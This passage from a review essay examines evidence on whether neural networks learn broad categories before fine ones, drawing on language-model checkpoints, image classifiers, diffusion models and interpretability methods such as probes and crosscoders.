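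A model could form features for single words before features for groups of words and still learn broad categories first, because a transformer gives every token its own vector before training begins, just as Rumelhart's network gives every item its own input unit. A feature that responds only to "known" may only show that the token's identity is still recognisable halfway through the network. It doesn't show that the model has learned how "known" differs in meaning from similar words.

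Inaba and colleagues could also have missed a brief stage of broad categories, because they looked only at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. GPT-2's verb classes appeared within the first few hundred steps, so if this model learns at a similar pace, such a stage could have begun and ended between two checkpoints. The labels also rest on the researchers' judgment, as they acknowledge, and cover only 100 of the 32,768 features at each checkpoint.

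The finding about English and Japanese is harder to dismiss. In the middle of training, more of the features were specific to one language, and features that connected the two became common only later. English and Japanese words seldom appear in the same context, which would explain why the model keeps them apart at first. But progressive differentiation describes only how categories divide, and connecting "cat" to its Japanese equivalent merges two of them. This merging is closer to what Carey called coalescence in children.

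*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models prefer "I love books" to "I love book", along with similar choices for verbs and pronouns. The Pythia models began to learn these forms by about 100 million tokens of training and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. To measure meaning, the researchers compared each word's vector with its vector at the end of training. The vectors began to approach their final positions well after 1 billion tokens and settled only after 100 billion. OLMo3, a newer model trained on far more text, showed the same order.

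This challenges broad-first learning less than it seems to. Choosing "books" over "book" requires distinguishing singular from plural, a distinction that applies to thousands of nouns and is one of the broadest in English. A word's final vector, by contrast, reflects everything the model has learned about the word. The vector for "robin" could move close to those for other animals long before it reaches its final position, because hundreds of finer adjustments would remain. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured when the vectors stop changing and did not test when animals separate from plants.

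Two other studies also found that models learn grammar early. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that an older type of language model learned parts of speech before topics. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, found that models learn where "let alone" can go in a sentence before they learn what it implies. A reader can infer from "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" that the tiny rock is easier to lift. Models learned to make this inference later, at about the time their general knowledge of the world was improving.

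### What the studies compare

These findings conflict less once one sees what each study treated as broad and as fine.

| Study | Broader side | Finer side | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Thrampoulidis | any animal, any plant | animals that live in water | broader |
| Jian and Manning | a class of verbs | one verb | broader, or both together |
| Inaba and colleagues | a meaning shared by several words | one token | finer |
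| Shirin Abkenar and colleagues | singular or plural | a word's final vector | broader |

Only Zhao and Thrampoulidis compared two levels of one taxonomy during training, and they used a tiny model and artificial sentences. Jian and Manning compared a class with its members, using the model's predictions. Inaba and colleagues also compared groups with single words, but they used internal features, which can change without affecting predictions. "Coarse before fine" can also describe how a finished model produces a text. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that broad labels are easier to recover than exact words during that process.

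None of these studies tested whether a language model trained on ordinary text separates plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. Jian and Manning's method could be adapted to test this. Researchers would choose common names for birds, fish, trees and flowers, put them into the same sentences, and record the model's next-word predictions at each checkpoint. They would measure how much more the predictions differ between plants and animals than within each group, and do the same for birds and fish and for individual birds.

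Each difference should be expressed as a share of its final size, so that the broad split doesn't seem to appear first merely because it is larger. The names would have to be about equally frequent at every level. The early checkpoints would also need to be close together, since Jian and Manning found two of their verb classes already clearly separate by step 300.

Finding that language models learn broad categories first would not show why they do. To test whether co-occurrence sets the order, researchers could train several small models from scratch on altered versions of the same text. In one version, they could swap words between sentences until birds shared more contexts with trees than with fish. The strongest mode of the co-occurrence table for these words would then no longer be the split between plants and animals, so a model guided by co-occurrence should learn a different distinction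 first. If the models still separated plants from animals first, the cause would have to be something other than the co-occurrence of these names, perhaps clues in the words' spelling or in the unaltered sentences.

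## Image networks and the several meanings of coarse and fine

Studies of language models disagree partly because they define "broad" differently, and research on images adds further meanings. When researchers write that a network learns from coarse to fine, they may mean any of these:

| What varies | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| categories | animals and vehicles | two breeds of terrier |
| the function the network computes | a simple rule | a rule with many exceptions |
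| spatial frequency | large areas of light and dark, which survive blurring | texture and sharp edges, which don't |
| size of the parts | a whole scene or paragraph | an eye, or two neighbouring words |

Progressive differentiation refers only to learning broad categories before fine ones. Learning simple functions before complex ones is called simplicity bias, and learning low frequencies before high ones is called the frequency principle. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) explain in *Hypernym Bias* that this principle concerns frequencies in the function the network learns, although people often apply it to the detail in a picture.

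A network can learn broad categories before narrow ones while also learning fine visual details before large shapes. Suppose a deep linear network has to name pictures of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals share a fine skin texture, the plants share a fine leaf texture, and each item has its own large outline. If texture and outline make up equal parts of each picture, the similarity is 0.5 between the two animals and between the two plants, and 0 between any animal and any plant.

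With a starting strength of 0.001, the animal–plant mode reaches half strength at 2.74τ and the canary–salmon mode at 5.13τ, according to the earlier formula for inputs that resemble one another. Texture provides two-thirds of the evidence for the animal–plant split, while the canary–salmon split depends entirely on outline. The network therefore learns the broad categories first, but mainly from small, high-frequency details, and relies more on large shapes later.

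### Image classifiers separate broad groups early

In this example the four names are unrelated, so the order comes entirely from the pictures. The same is true of a standard image classifier. The ImageNet competition data contain about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the labels don't show that two classes are both dogs. In Rumelhart's network, by contrast, the inputs were unrelated and the groups came from the outputs.

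In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) counted how often the network AlexNet mistook each class for each other class. After one epoch, the network tended to confuse natural objects with other natural objects, and man-made objects with other man-made objects. In the second epoch, smaller groups emerged within these two. By the end of training, most of the remaining errors were within narrow groups, such as types of dog.

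Some errors will stay within a large group by chance. To control for this, Malashin and colleagues later divided the 1,000 classes into 522 man-made objects, 398 animals and 80 others, and compared these groups with random groups of the same sizes. Random errors would still fall within the right group 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080², or 44%, of the time. Their trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, assigned 79% of new photographs to the exact class and 97.7% to the right group, so about 89% of its errors were within the right group.

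The network also learned the real groups much sooner. It reached 95% of its best accuracy on them after 6 epochs, compared with 64 for the random groups. Malashin and colleagues repeated the test on animals alone, dividing them into more and more groups:

| Number of animal groups | Epochs needed for real groups | Epochs needed for random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 |
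| 18 | 48 | 114 |

Image classifiers keep confusing classes within a broad group long after they have mostly stopped confusing the groups. But learning at the different levels overlaps. ResNet-50's accuracy on the three broad groups kept improving until the end of its 200 epochs, when it still put 2.3% of photographs in the wrong group.

The hierarchy in the network's representations can also fade. Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between classes in the network with the number of links between them in WordNet. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. A network that fits its training photographs almost perfectly tends to place all the classes equally far apart, which removes the information about which are related. Similarly, in the small linear network, the canary ended up almost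 as far from the salmon as from the oak.

A more recent result gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, trained a network on 100 classes in 20 groups and split its error signal into a part that distinguishes groups and a part that distinguishes classes within them. The within-group share rose from 0.68 to 0.74 over 200 epochs, as would be expected if the network learns to distinguish the groups before the classes within them. They call this analysis preliminary.

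Image networks learn broad groups before fine ones only if the broad groups look different from each other. Alsallakh and colleagues found units that responded to birds or mammals as a group, often because of shape, pose or background, but none that did so for devices, which have little in common visually. In *H²EDL* (2026), when an ordinary classifier misidentified an aircraft in a photograph, it still got the manufacturer right only 38.9% of the time. Aircraft from different manufacturers can look much alike, so there is little in the images to make a classifier learn the manufacturer before the model.

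### Frequencies, layers and simplicity

A blurred photograph may still show that something is an animal but not which breed of dog it is, so networks might learn broad categories first because they learn low frequencies first. To test this, Malashin and colleagues showed blurred photographs to ResNet-50 at epochs 10 and 195 of its training. If the explanation were right, blurring should have hurt performance less at epoch 10, but they found no such tendency for either the broad groups or the individual classes. A transformer trained on images gave the same result. This rules out a simple explanation from image frequencies, but it doesn't test the original frequency principle, which is very hard to measure for functions with as many inputs as a photograph has pixels.

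Alsallakh and colleagues had a different explanation. In AlexNet, the early layers, which detect small and simple features, settled within the first two epochs, while the deeper layers kept changing. Simple classifiers trained on the early layers could separate the broad groups nearly as well as the whole network. If they are right, the network learns broad categories first because it learns small features first.

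Malashin and colleagues couldn't confirm this in newer networks. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, a probe on the first set of layers classified images into three groups with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for a probe on the last set. Always answering "man-made" would have been right about 52% of the time, so the early layers contain some information about the groups, but much less than the later ones. AlexNet has a different design, and the two studies used different groups, so both results could be correct.

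Malashin and colleagues favor simplicity bias as the explanation for the broad-to-fine order. They call a feature simple if it occurs often, and features shared by many classes occur more often than those of a single class. This is close to Rogers and McClelland's argument that what a network learns about similar items adds up. But a broad distinction isn't always easy to compute. ResNet-50 made 38% fewer errors than ResNet-18 on the three broad groups and 30% fewer on the individual classes. If broad distinctions needed only a simple function, the larger network's advantage should have been smaller there.

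### Training on eight broad classes

A separate question is whether broad distinctions are useful to learn. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch on the ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 labels with between 2 and 64 broad ones. To make these labels, they found the directions along which an existing network's representations of the photographs varied most, then split the photographs in half along each direction, so three splits produced eight classes.

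About 12,000 people had judged the similarity of objects by choosing the odd one out of three pictures, in 4.7 million trials covering 1,854 kinds of object. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched these judgements better than a network of the same design trained on all 1,000. The best eight-class network also matched them better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including much larger ones. Networks trained on broad labels with only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the data, still did better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

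The broad labels came from already trained networks, so they may have carried some of what those networks had learned. Mehta and Bonner therefore made another eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these also beat training on 1,000 classes, though by less. Training on classes based on raw pixel values did not have this advantage, so the broad distinctions have to be meaningful.

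The test may favour broad categories. Someone shown a gorilla, an engine and a stick of asparagus can answer using only very broad differences. The eight-class network did better for animals, food and every other large category that Mehta and Bonner examined, but they scored each object by its similarity to all the others. A network could therefore do well by separating animals from tools, without matching people's judgements about which animals are alike.

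Mehta and Bonner chose how broad the labels were and compared the networks after training, so these results aren't evidence about the order of learning. A network trained on eight classes never has to learn the finer distinctions, so its results can't show whether it would have learned them later. The 1,000-class network may well have separated the broad groups first and still ended up with representations less like people's. Testing its checkpoints against the same judgements would show whether its representations were more like people's in the middle of training, when ResNet-50's were closest to WordNet.

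Alsallakh and colleagues had already used broad labels to improve AlexNet. They added outputs to its early layers and trained these to recognise broad groups, starting with three groups at the first layer. The share of photographs whose correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. But few of today's best classifiers use such labels, and Malashin and colleagues suggest this is because networks learn the groups without them.

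### Generative models learn short-range structure first

Models that produce text or pictures seem to learn in the opposite direction. A diffusion model learns to repair damaged data, such as a picture covered in random noise or text with missing words. It can then produce a new picture or text by starting from pure noise or a blank text and repairing it in steps.

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, studied what diffusion models learn first. They used an artificial language, the random hierarchy model. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a short string of symbols, other rules replace each of those, and so on down to the visible tokens. With two symbols per string and three levels of replacement, a sentence has eight tokens. Each symbol has m possible strings, all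 equally likely, and no two symbols share a string.

The models started with the lowest rules, which govern neighbouring tokens, and learned the rules for whole sentences last. Each level took about m times as many training sentences as the one below, because tokens further apart in the tree are less strongly correlated. Each extra level divides the correlation by √m. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the weaker correlation takes m times as much data. If m is 4, each level halves the correlation and requires four times as many sentences.

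Favero and colleagues found a similar order in a text model trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. After about 100 million tokens, the model produced phrases such as "highly weapons batch floor despite". After a billion, it wrote phrases that were mostly grammatical but didn't form a coherent passage. After ten billion, it could write a long sentence about winter and a match against Juventus, though it still made little sense. The researchers confirmed by measurement that correlations between words extended over longer distances as training went on.

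An image model also produced textures before it could produce whole objects. But large patches of colour and vague shapes appeared before clear details, so even in this model the order wasn't always from small to large.

This local-first order is compatible with progressive differentiation because the two hierarchies consist of different relations. A lower level in the random hierarchy model is part of a higher one, as an eye is part of a head, whereas a lower level in a hierarchy of categories is a kind of the higher one, as a canary is a kind of bird. A model can learn from pairs of neighbouring words that animal names often come before "ate" and plant names before "bloomed". It could therefore separate plants from animals long before it could write a coherent paragraph about either, and separate canaries from robins later still.

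Both orders may arise because the network learns the stronger pattern first. Neighbouring words are more strongly correlated than distant ones.

### Training time and the steps of generation

A diffusion model also builds each sample in a certain order, which can differ from the order in which it learned. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied generation in a trained model. They added noise to a photograph, stopped at a chosen point, and let the model remove the noise.

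When a picture was restored after a little noise was added, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. When noise was added to about the halfway point of the process, the restored picture suddenly began to show a different kind of thing. When the model generates a picture, it therefore settles what the picture shows around the middle of the process and can still change small details near the end. A model can work in this order even if it learned to produce textures before whole objects.

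Generation doesn't simply go from coarse to fine either, since some details survived even when the category changed. For example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. Noise also hides high spatial frequencies before low ones, but *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) distinguishes this frequency ordering from the hierarchy of parts, in which a low-level feature can be an eye or a mouth.

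For text, *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* used probes to track what a fully trained model represented about each missing word over 32 steps of generation. The probes' accuracy rose from 59.8% to 62.3% for the word's broad meaning and from 13.4% to 15.5% for the exact word. Accuracy was higher for broad meaning partly because there were far fewer broad labels to choose from. Both scores rose by about two percentage points, so there is little evidence that broad meaning emerged first during generation. The results also don't show what the model learned first in training.

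## What representations followed through training can show

Most of the evidence about the order in which networks learn comes from comparing checkpoints, the copies of a network's weights that researchers save during training. Researchers disagree about how much these comparisons can explain.

One view is that watching a representation form explains why it has its final shape. Developmental interpretability, which studies the training process as well as the finished network, is based on a similar idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the field's central claim as the idea that many properties hard to analyse in a fixed checkpoint make sense once one knows how they developed. The other view is that a series of checkpoints only describes what happened, and that explaining it requires a theory or an intervention, in which researchers change something and observe the effect.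 Mechanistic interpretability, which traces computations to particular parts of a network, relies on interventions. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), researchers in that field confirm what a part does by, for example, removing its output.

The semantic networks are a good test of these views, because researchers followed their representations first and worked out the mathematics later.

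### What the trajectories left open

Rogers and McClelland attributed the shared path of the canary and the salmon on their map to the properties that animals have in common, but other explanations also fit that path. The logistic function might have caused the stages, the network might have learned the most frequent properties first, or any learner that corrects its errors might start with the largest differences. To argue against the frequency explanation, they had to compare properties that differed in frequency. They tested the role of shared properties by changing the training facts.

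Saxe and colleagues addressed the other two explanations. Their deep linear network separates broad categories first without a logistic function, while a shallow network, which also learns by correcting its errors, does not separate them in that order. The order therefore depends on the hidden layer. The mathematics also shows how long each distinction takes to learn and the conditions under which the order disappears or reverses, which the map cannot show.

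It also counts against the strong form of the first view. Braun and colleagues' linear network with large, balanced starting weights reached the same final representations as one with small weights, but without going through the stages. So the stages can't have given the representations their shape, although we could only tell which network had gone through them by following both through training.

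Saxe and colleagues call progressive differentiation "an inevitable consequence of deep-learning dynamics" when the data are hierarchical. They proved this for linear networks that start with small weights. As evidence that the explanation extends to Rumelhart's nonlinear network, they compare the trajectories in the two networks' maps, which look alike.

### Recording and comparing checkpoints

To compare checkpoints, researchers give each one the same inputs and record the activity of the same layer. They can then calculate the distances between the items' activity patterns, as Rogers and McClelland did, or train a probe to read a distinction from the activity.

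A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with which word. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, therefore train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the first probe's. If the first probe is right 80% of the time and the second 50%, only the remaining 30 points count as evidence that the network represents the distinction.

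Distances between items' hidden representations are easier to compare across training runs than the activity of single hidden units. In the solution for the linear network, the weights into the hidden layer include a matrix Q that the data don't determine. The weights out of the hidden layer include the inverse of Q, so Q has no effect on the outputs. If the starting weights are small, Q is close to a pure rotation, which changes the activity of single hidden units but not the distances between items.

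The table shows the final positions of three items from the earlier four-item example in two possible runs. It includes only the animal–plant and bird–fish modes, and the positions in the second run are those of the first rotated by 45 degrees.

| Item | Run 1, unit A | Run 1, unit B | Run 2, unit A | Run 2, unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| salmon | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
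| oak | −0.66 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

In the first run, unit A separates animals from plants. In the second, it responds mainly to the salmon, and neither unit gives the canary and the salmon similar values. In both runs, though, the canary is 1.41 from the salmon and 1.49 from the oak, so someone comparing only unit A would wrongly conclude that the networks had learned different things. With larger starting weights, Q can also stretch the arrangement, so distances may differ between runs too.

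Q stays the same throughout a run of the idealised linear network, so each unit keeps its meaning, but this isn't true of language models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most of the directions they followed in Pythia models turned by nearly a right angle around step 1,000. A probe trained before that point could fail afterwards even if the model still represented the distinction, so researchers usually train a new probe at each checkpoint.

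### Matching learned features across checkpoints

A probe can find only distinctions that a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but a feature's number in an autoencoder trained on the network at step 1,000 needn't correspond to the same number in one trained on it at step 10,000. Inaba and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately, so they could compare the proportions of different types of feature but couldn't follow any one feature through training.

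A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. Each feature has a single activation for a given piece of text, shared by all the checkpoints, and a separate vector for each checkpoint. Multiplying the activation by the vector gives the feature's contribution to the model's activity at that checkpoint. The crosscoder's training penalises unnecessary contributions, so a feature's vector shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the model doesn't use it. The length of the vector therefore shows how strong the feature is at each checkpoint.

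Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Some features were present in the untrained model and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly. In the larger of their two models, features that respond to the previous word appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that detect repeated sequences appeared mostly after step 10,000. Another language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Complexity also differs from narrowness, since a feature for all animals might be more complex than one for the word "robin".

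A feature can be strong without affecting what the model does. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much setting each feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". They divided each feature's effect at each of three checkpoints by the sum of its effects at all three. For a feature that detects the noun "woman", the shares were 0.55 after one billion tokens of training, 0.10 after four billion and 0.34 at the end. For one that detects plural nouns for people, such as "students", the shares at the same checkpoints were 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30.

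Like Inaba and colleagues' results, this looks like a move from single words to groups. The same caution applies, because the model receives each token as a separate input from the start. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated most of the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature, and they acknowledge that such estimates don't strictly establish causes.

Crosscoders can also split one concept between two features, which might make it seem that one concept had faded and another had replaced it. Ge and colleagues occasionally saw splitting among very active features. One way to check for it is to test whether the fading feature and the new one respond to the same texts, and whether a probe for the concept keeps working throughout.

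### Word categories in Pythia's output weights

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing when semantic categories form in a language model trained on ordinary text. It studies the unembedding matrix, or readout, which turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Each token has its own row of weights, and its score is the sum of the hidden state's entries, each multiplied by the matching weight in that row.

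The researchers took 35 categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals, each with at least 20 whole-word tokens. At each of 32 checkpoints, they trained a probe on two-thirds of the rows to tell a category's tokens from all others, and tested it on the rest. They scored the probe by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on members and on non-members, so chance is 0.5. In Pythia-160M, the median score rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

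He and colleagues count a category as having appeared once its score is at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its score before training, at three successive checkpoints. They date its onset to the first of the three. By this rule, all 35 categories appeared between steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through Pythia's 143,000 training steps.

Several baselines tested whether the probes were detecting meaning. One replaced each category with random tokens similar in frequency, length and other respects, and another shuffled the labels among similar tokens. The researchers repeated each 20 times. By step 512, 33 of the 35 real categories scored above the 95th percentile of both baselines, and by step 1,000 all of them did. A third baseline was a probe that used only information such as a token's frequency and length. The real probes' median score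 didn't exceed this probe's until step 512, so some of the 19 onsets at step 256 may reflect frequency or length instead of meaning.

Another concern was that variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", could be split between the training and test rows. When He and colleagues kept such variants together, 34 of the 35 categories still appeared by step 1,000. The exception, nouns for relations, stayed at chance throughout, so its original onset must have come from having variants of the same words in both sets.

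### What so narrow a window implies

Pythia has only four checkpoints from step 128 to step 1,000 (128, 256, 512 and 1,000), so each of the 35 categories can have only one of four dates. Nineteen are dated to step 256, which means at least 206 of the 595 possible pairs have the same date, however the other 16 are distributed. The study is therefore good evidence that word categories appear early in the readout, but weak evidence about their order.

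It doesn't test progressive differentiation either, because each word belongs to at most one of the 35 categories and no category is a subdivision of another. A test would need nested groups, such as animals, birds and songbirds.

Even then, these checkpoints might be too far apart. In the earlier seven-word example, birds and fish took 1.4 times as long to separate as plants and animals. If each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the one before, two events separated by that ratio will fall between the same two checkpoints about half the time. Between steps 128 and 256, the model trains on about 270 million tokens, so it could learn a whole sequence of distinctions that no checkpoint records.

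Wang and colleagues treat two events as simultaneous if they are less than half a checkpoint interval apart. Applying that rule to categories would leave many ties, which is better than reporting an order the data can't support. Repeating the analysis on other training runs would also help. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used nine extra runs of each of the smaller Pythia models, with only the random seed changed. If birds separate before fish in one run and after them in the next, their order in a single run is weak evidence of a general pattern.

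### Different measurements give different dates

A distinction may appear in a model's hidden states and in its answers at different points in training. He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, a probe of the hidden state could tell whether the subject was singular or plural 93% of the time, but the model chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. Its choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint they compared. A researcher who looked only at the model's answers would date this ability later than one who used a probe.

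The researchers tested part of the explanation by training small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The typical readout feature was strongest at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the normal rate. The final losses were almost the same. When the readout changes can therefore depend on a training setting that has little to do with the data. The researchers trained only one model at each setting, but the shift was consistent.

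Wang and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated the assumption that a rise in a probe's score shows when a model acquires a concept. They propose another measure, "Concept Energy", based on how sensitive the model's prediction error is to changes in its internal activity. They calculate how much of this sensitivity lies in the directions a probe uses, compared with random directions. Each doubling adds 1 to the score, so eight times as much sensitivity gives a score of 3. They then subtract the score calculated in the same way for a probe trained on random labels.

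In Pythia-1B, the first clear peak in this measure came before the steepest rise in probe scores for 9 of 12 concepts. The comparison may favour that order, since a curve's first peak can come well before its highest one. Some concepts had several peaks, so giving them a single date may be misleading.

### Trees and thresholds that produce an order

Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any data, so part of the tree can look right by chance. Rumelhart's eight items form 28 pairs, and 12 of these are two plants or two animals, so the first join in a random tree will fall within one of those groups 43% of the time. To check a tree, researchers can shuffle each unit's activity among the items, redraw the tree many times, and count how often the shuffled data produce a gap between the groups at least as wide as the original.

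A threshold can also make one category appear to be learned before another. Suppose the probe score for animals rises from 0.50 to 0.95 over training, and the score for tools rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Both scores complete 5% of their rise by step 128, 20% by step 256 and 50% by step 512.

| Step | Animals | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

With a threshold of 0.55, animals appear at step 256 and tools at step 512, even though the two scores rise at the same proportional rate. Both appear at step 512 if each category is dated by when its score completes half its own rise. An order of appearance should hold under both methods and across a range of thresholds.

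### What sparse checkpoints and averages hide

In He and colleagues' main analysis of Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout's features were strong early in training and then faded. When they fitted new features to the same model using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the figure fell to 0.02%. The drop came from leaving out the early checkpoints. Researchers can test whether a conclusion depends on the choice of checkpoints by repeating the analysis without some of them. If the conclusion changes, they need more checkpoints from the part of training they left out.

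Averages can hide sudden changes. If a model learns 100 skills, each in a single jump but at different times, its average error falls in 100 small steps that look like a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps by following the error on each example and grouping examples whose errors changed in similar ways.

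One example may need several skills, so they also divided each change in error among the different directions in which the weights can move. If the error falls by 2 for each unit the weights move in some direction, and they move 0.1 that way, that direction accounts for a fall of about 0.2. Their method also corrects for curvature.

In a test on a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary error curves recovered the position of the digit. Dividing up the changes also showed when the model learned to carry. For progressive differentiation, the simplest check is to plot every category and every training run separately before averaging, because an average over all bird pairs could look gradual even if each pair separated suddenly.

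### When easy distinctions take up most of the distance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to output two facts about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The network learned to output both with perfect accuracy on new lists.

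In the network's last hidden layer, however, the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard fact for about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Since variance grows with the square of distance, lists that differed only on the easy fact were roughly three times as far apart as lists that differed only on the hard one. A two-dimensional map of the representations showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy fact.

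If broad categories are easier to learn, a map could hide finer ones that the network has already learned. The easy fact's share of the variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while it was learning the hard fact. A widening gap between plants and animals therefore doesn't show that a network is still learning to tell them apart.

To check for this, researchers can train a separate probe for each distinction. They can also subtract the average animal pattern from each animal's pattern and the average plant pattern from each plant's, then recalculate the distances. This removes the broad difference and makes any finer groups easier to see. They can then remove the direction a probe uses to test whether the network's answers depend on it.

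Lampinen and colleagues also trained some networks on the hard fact first. This narrowed the gap in variance between the two facts, although the easy one still accounted for more. The intervention showed that the order of learning affected the final representations in these networks, as the first view would predict.
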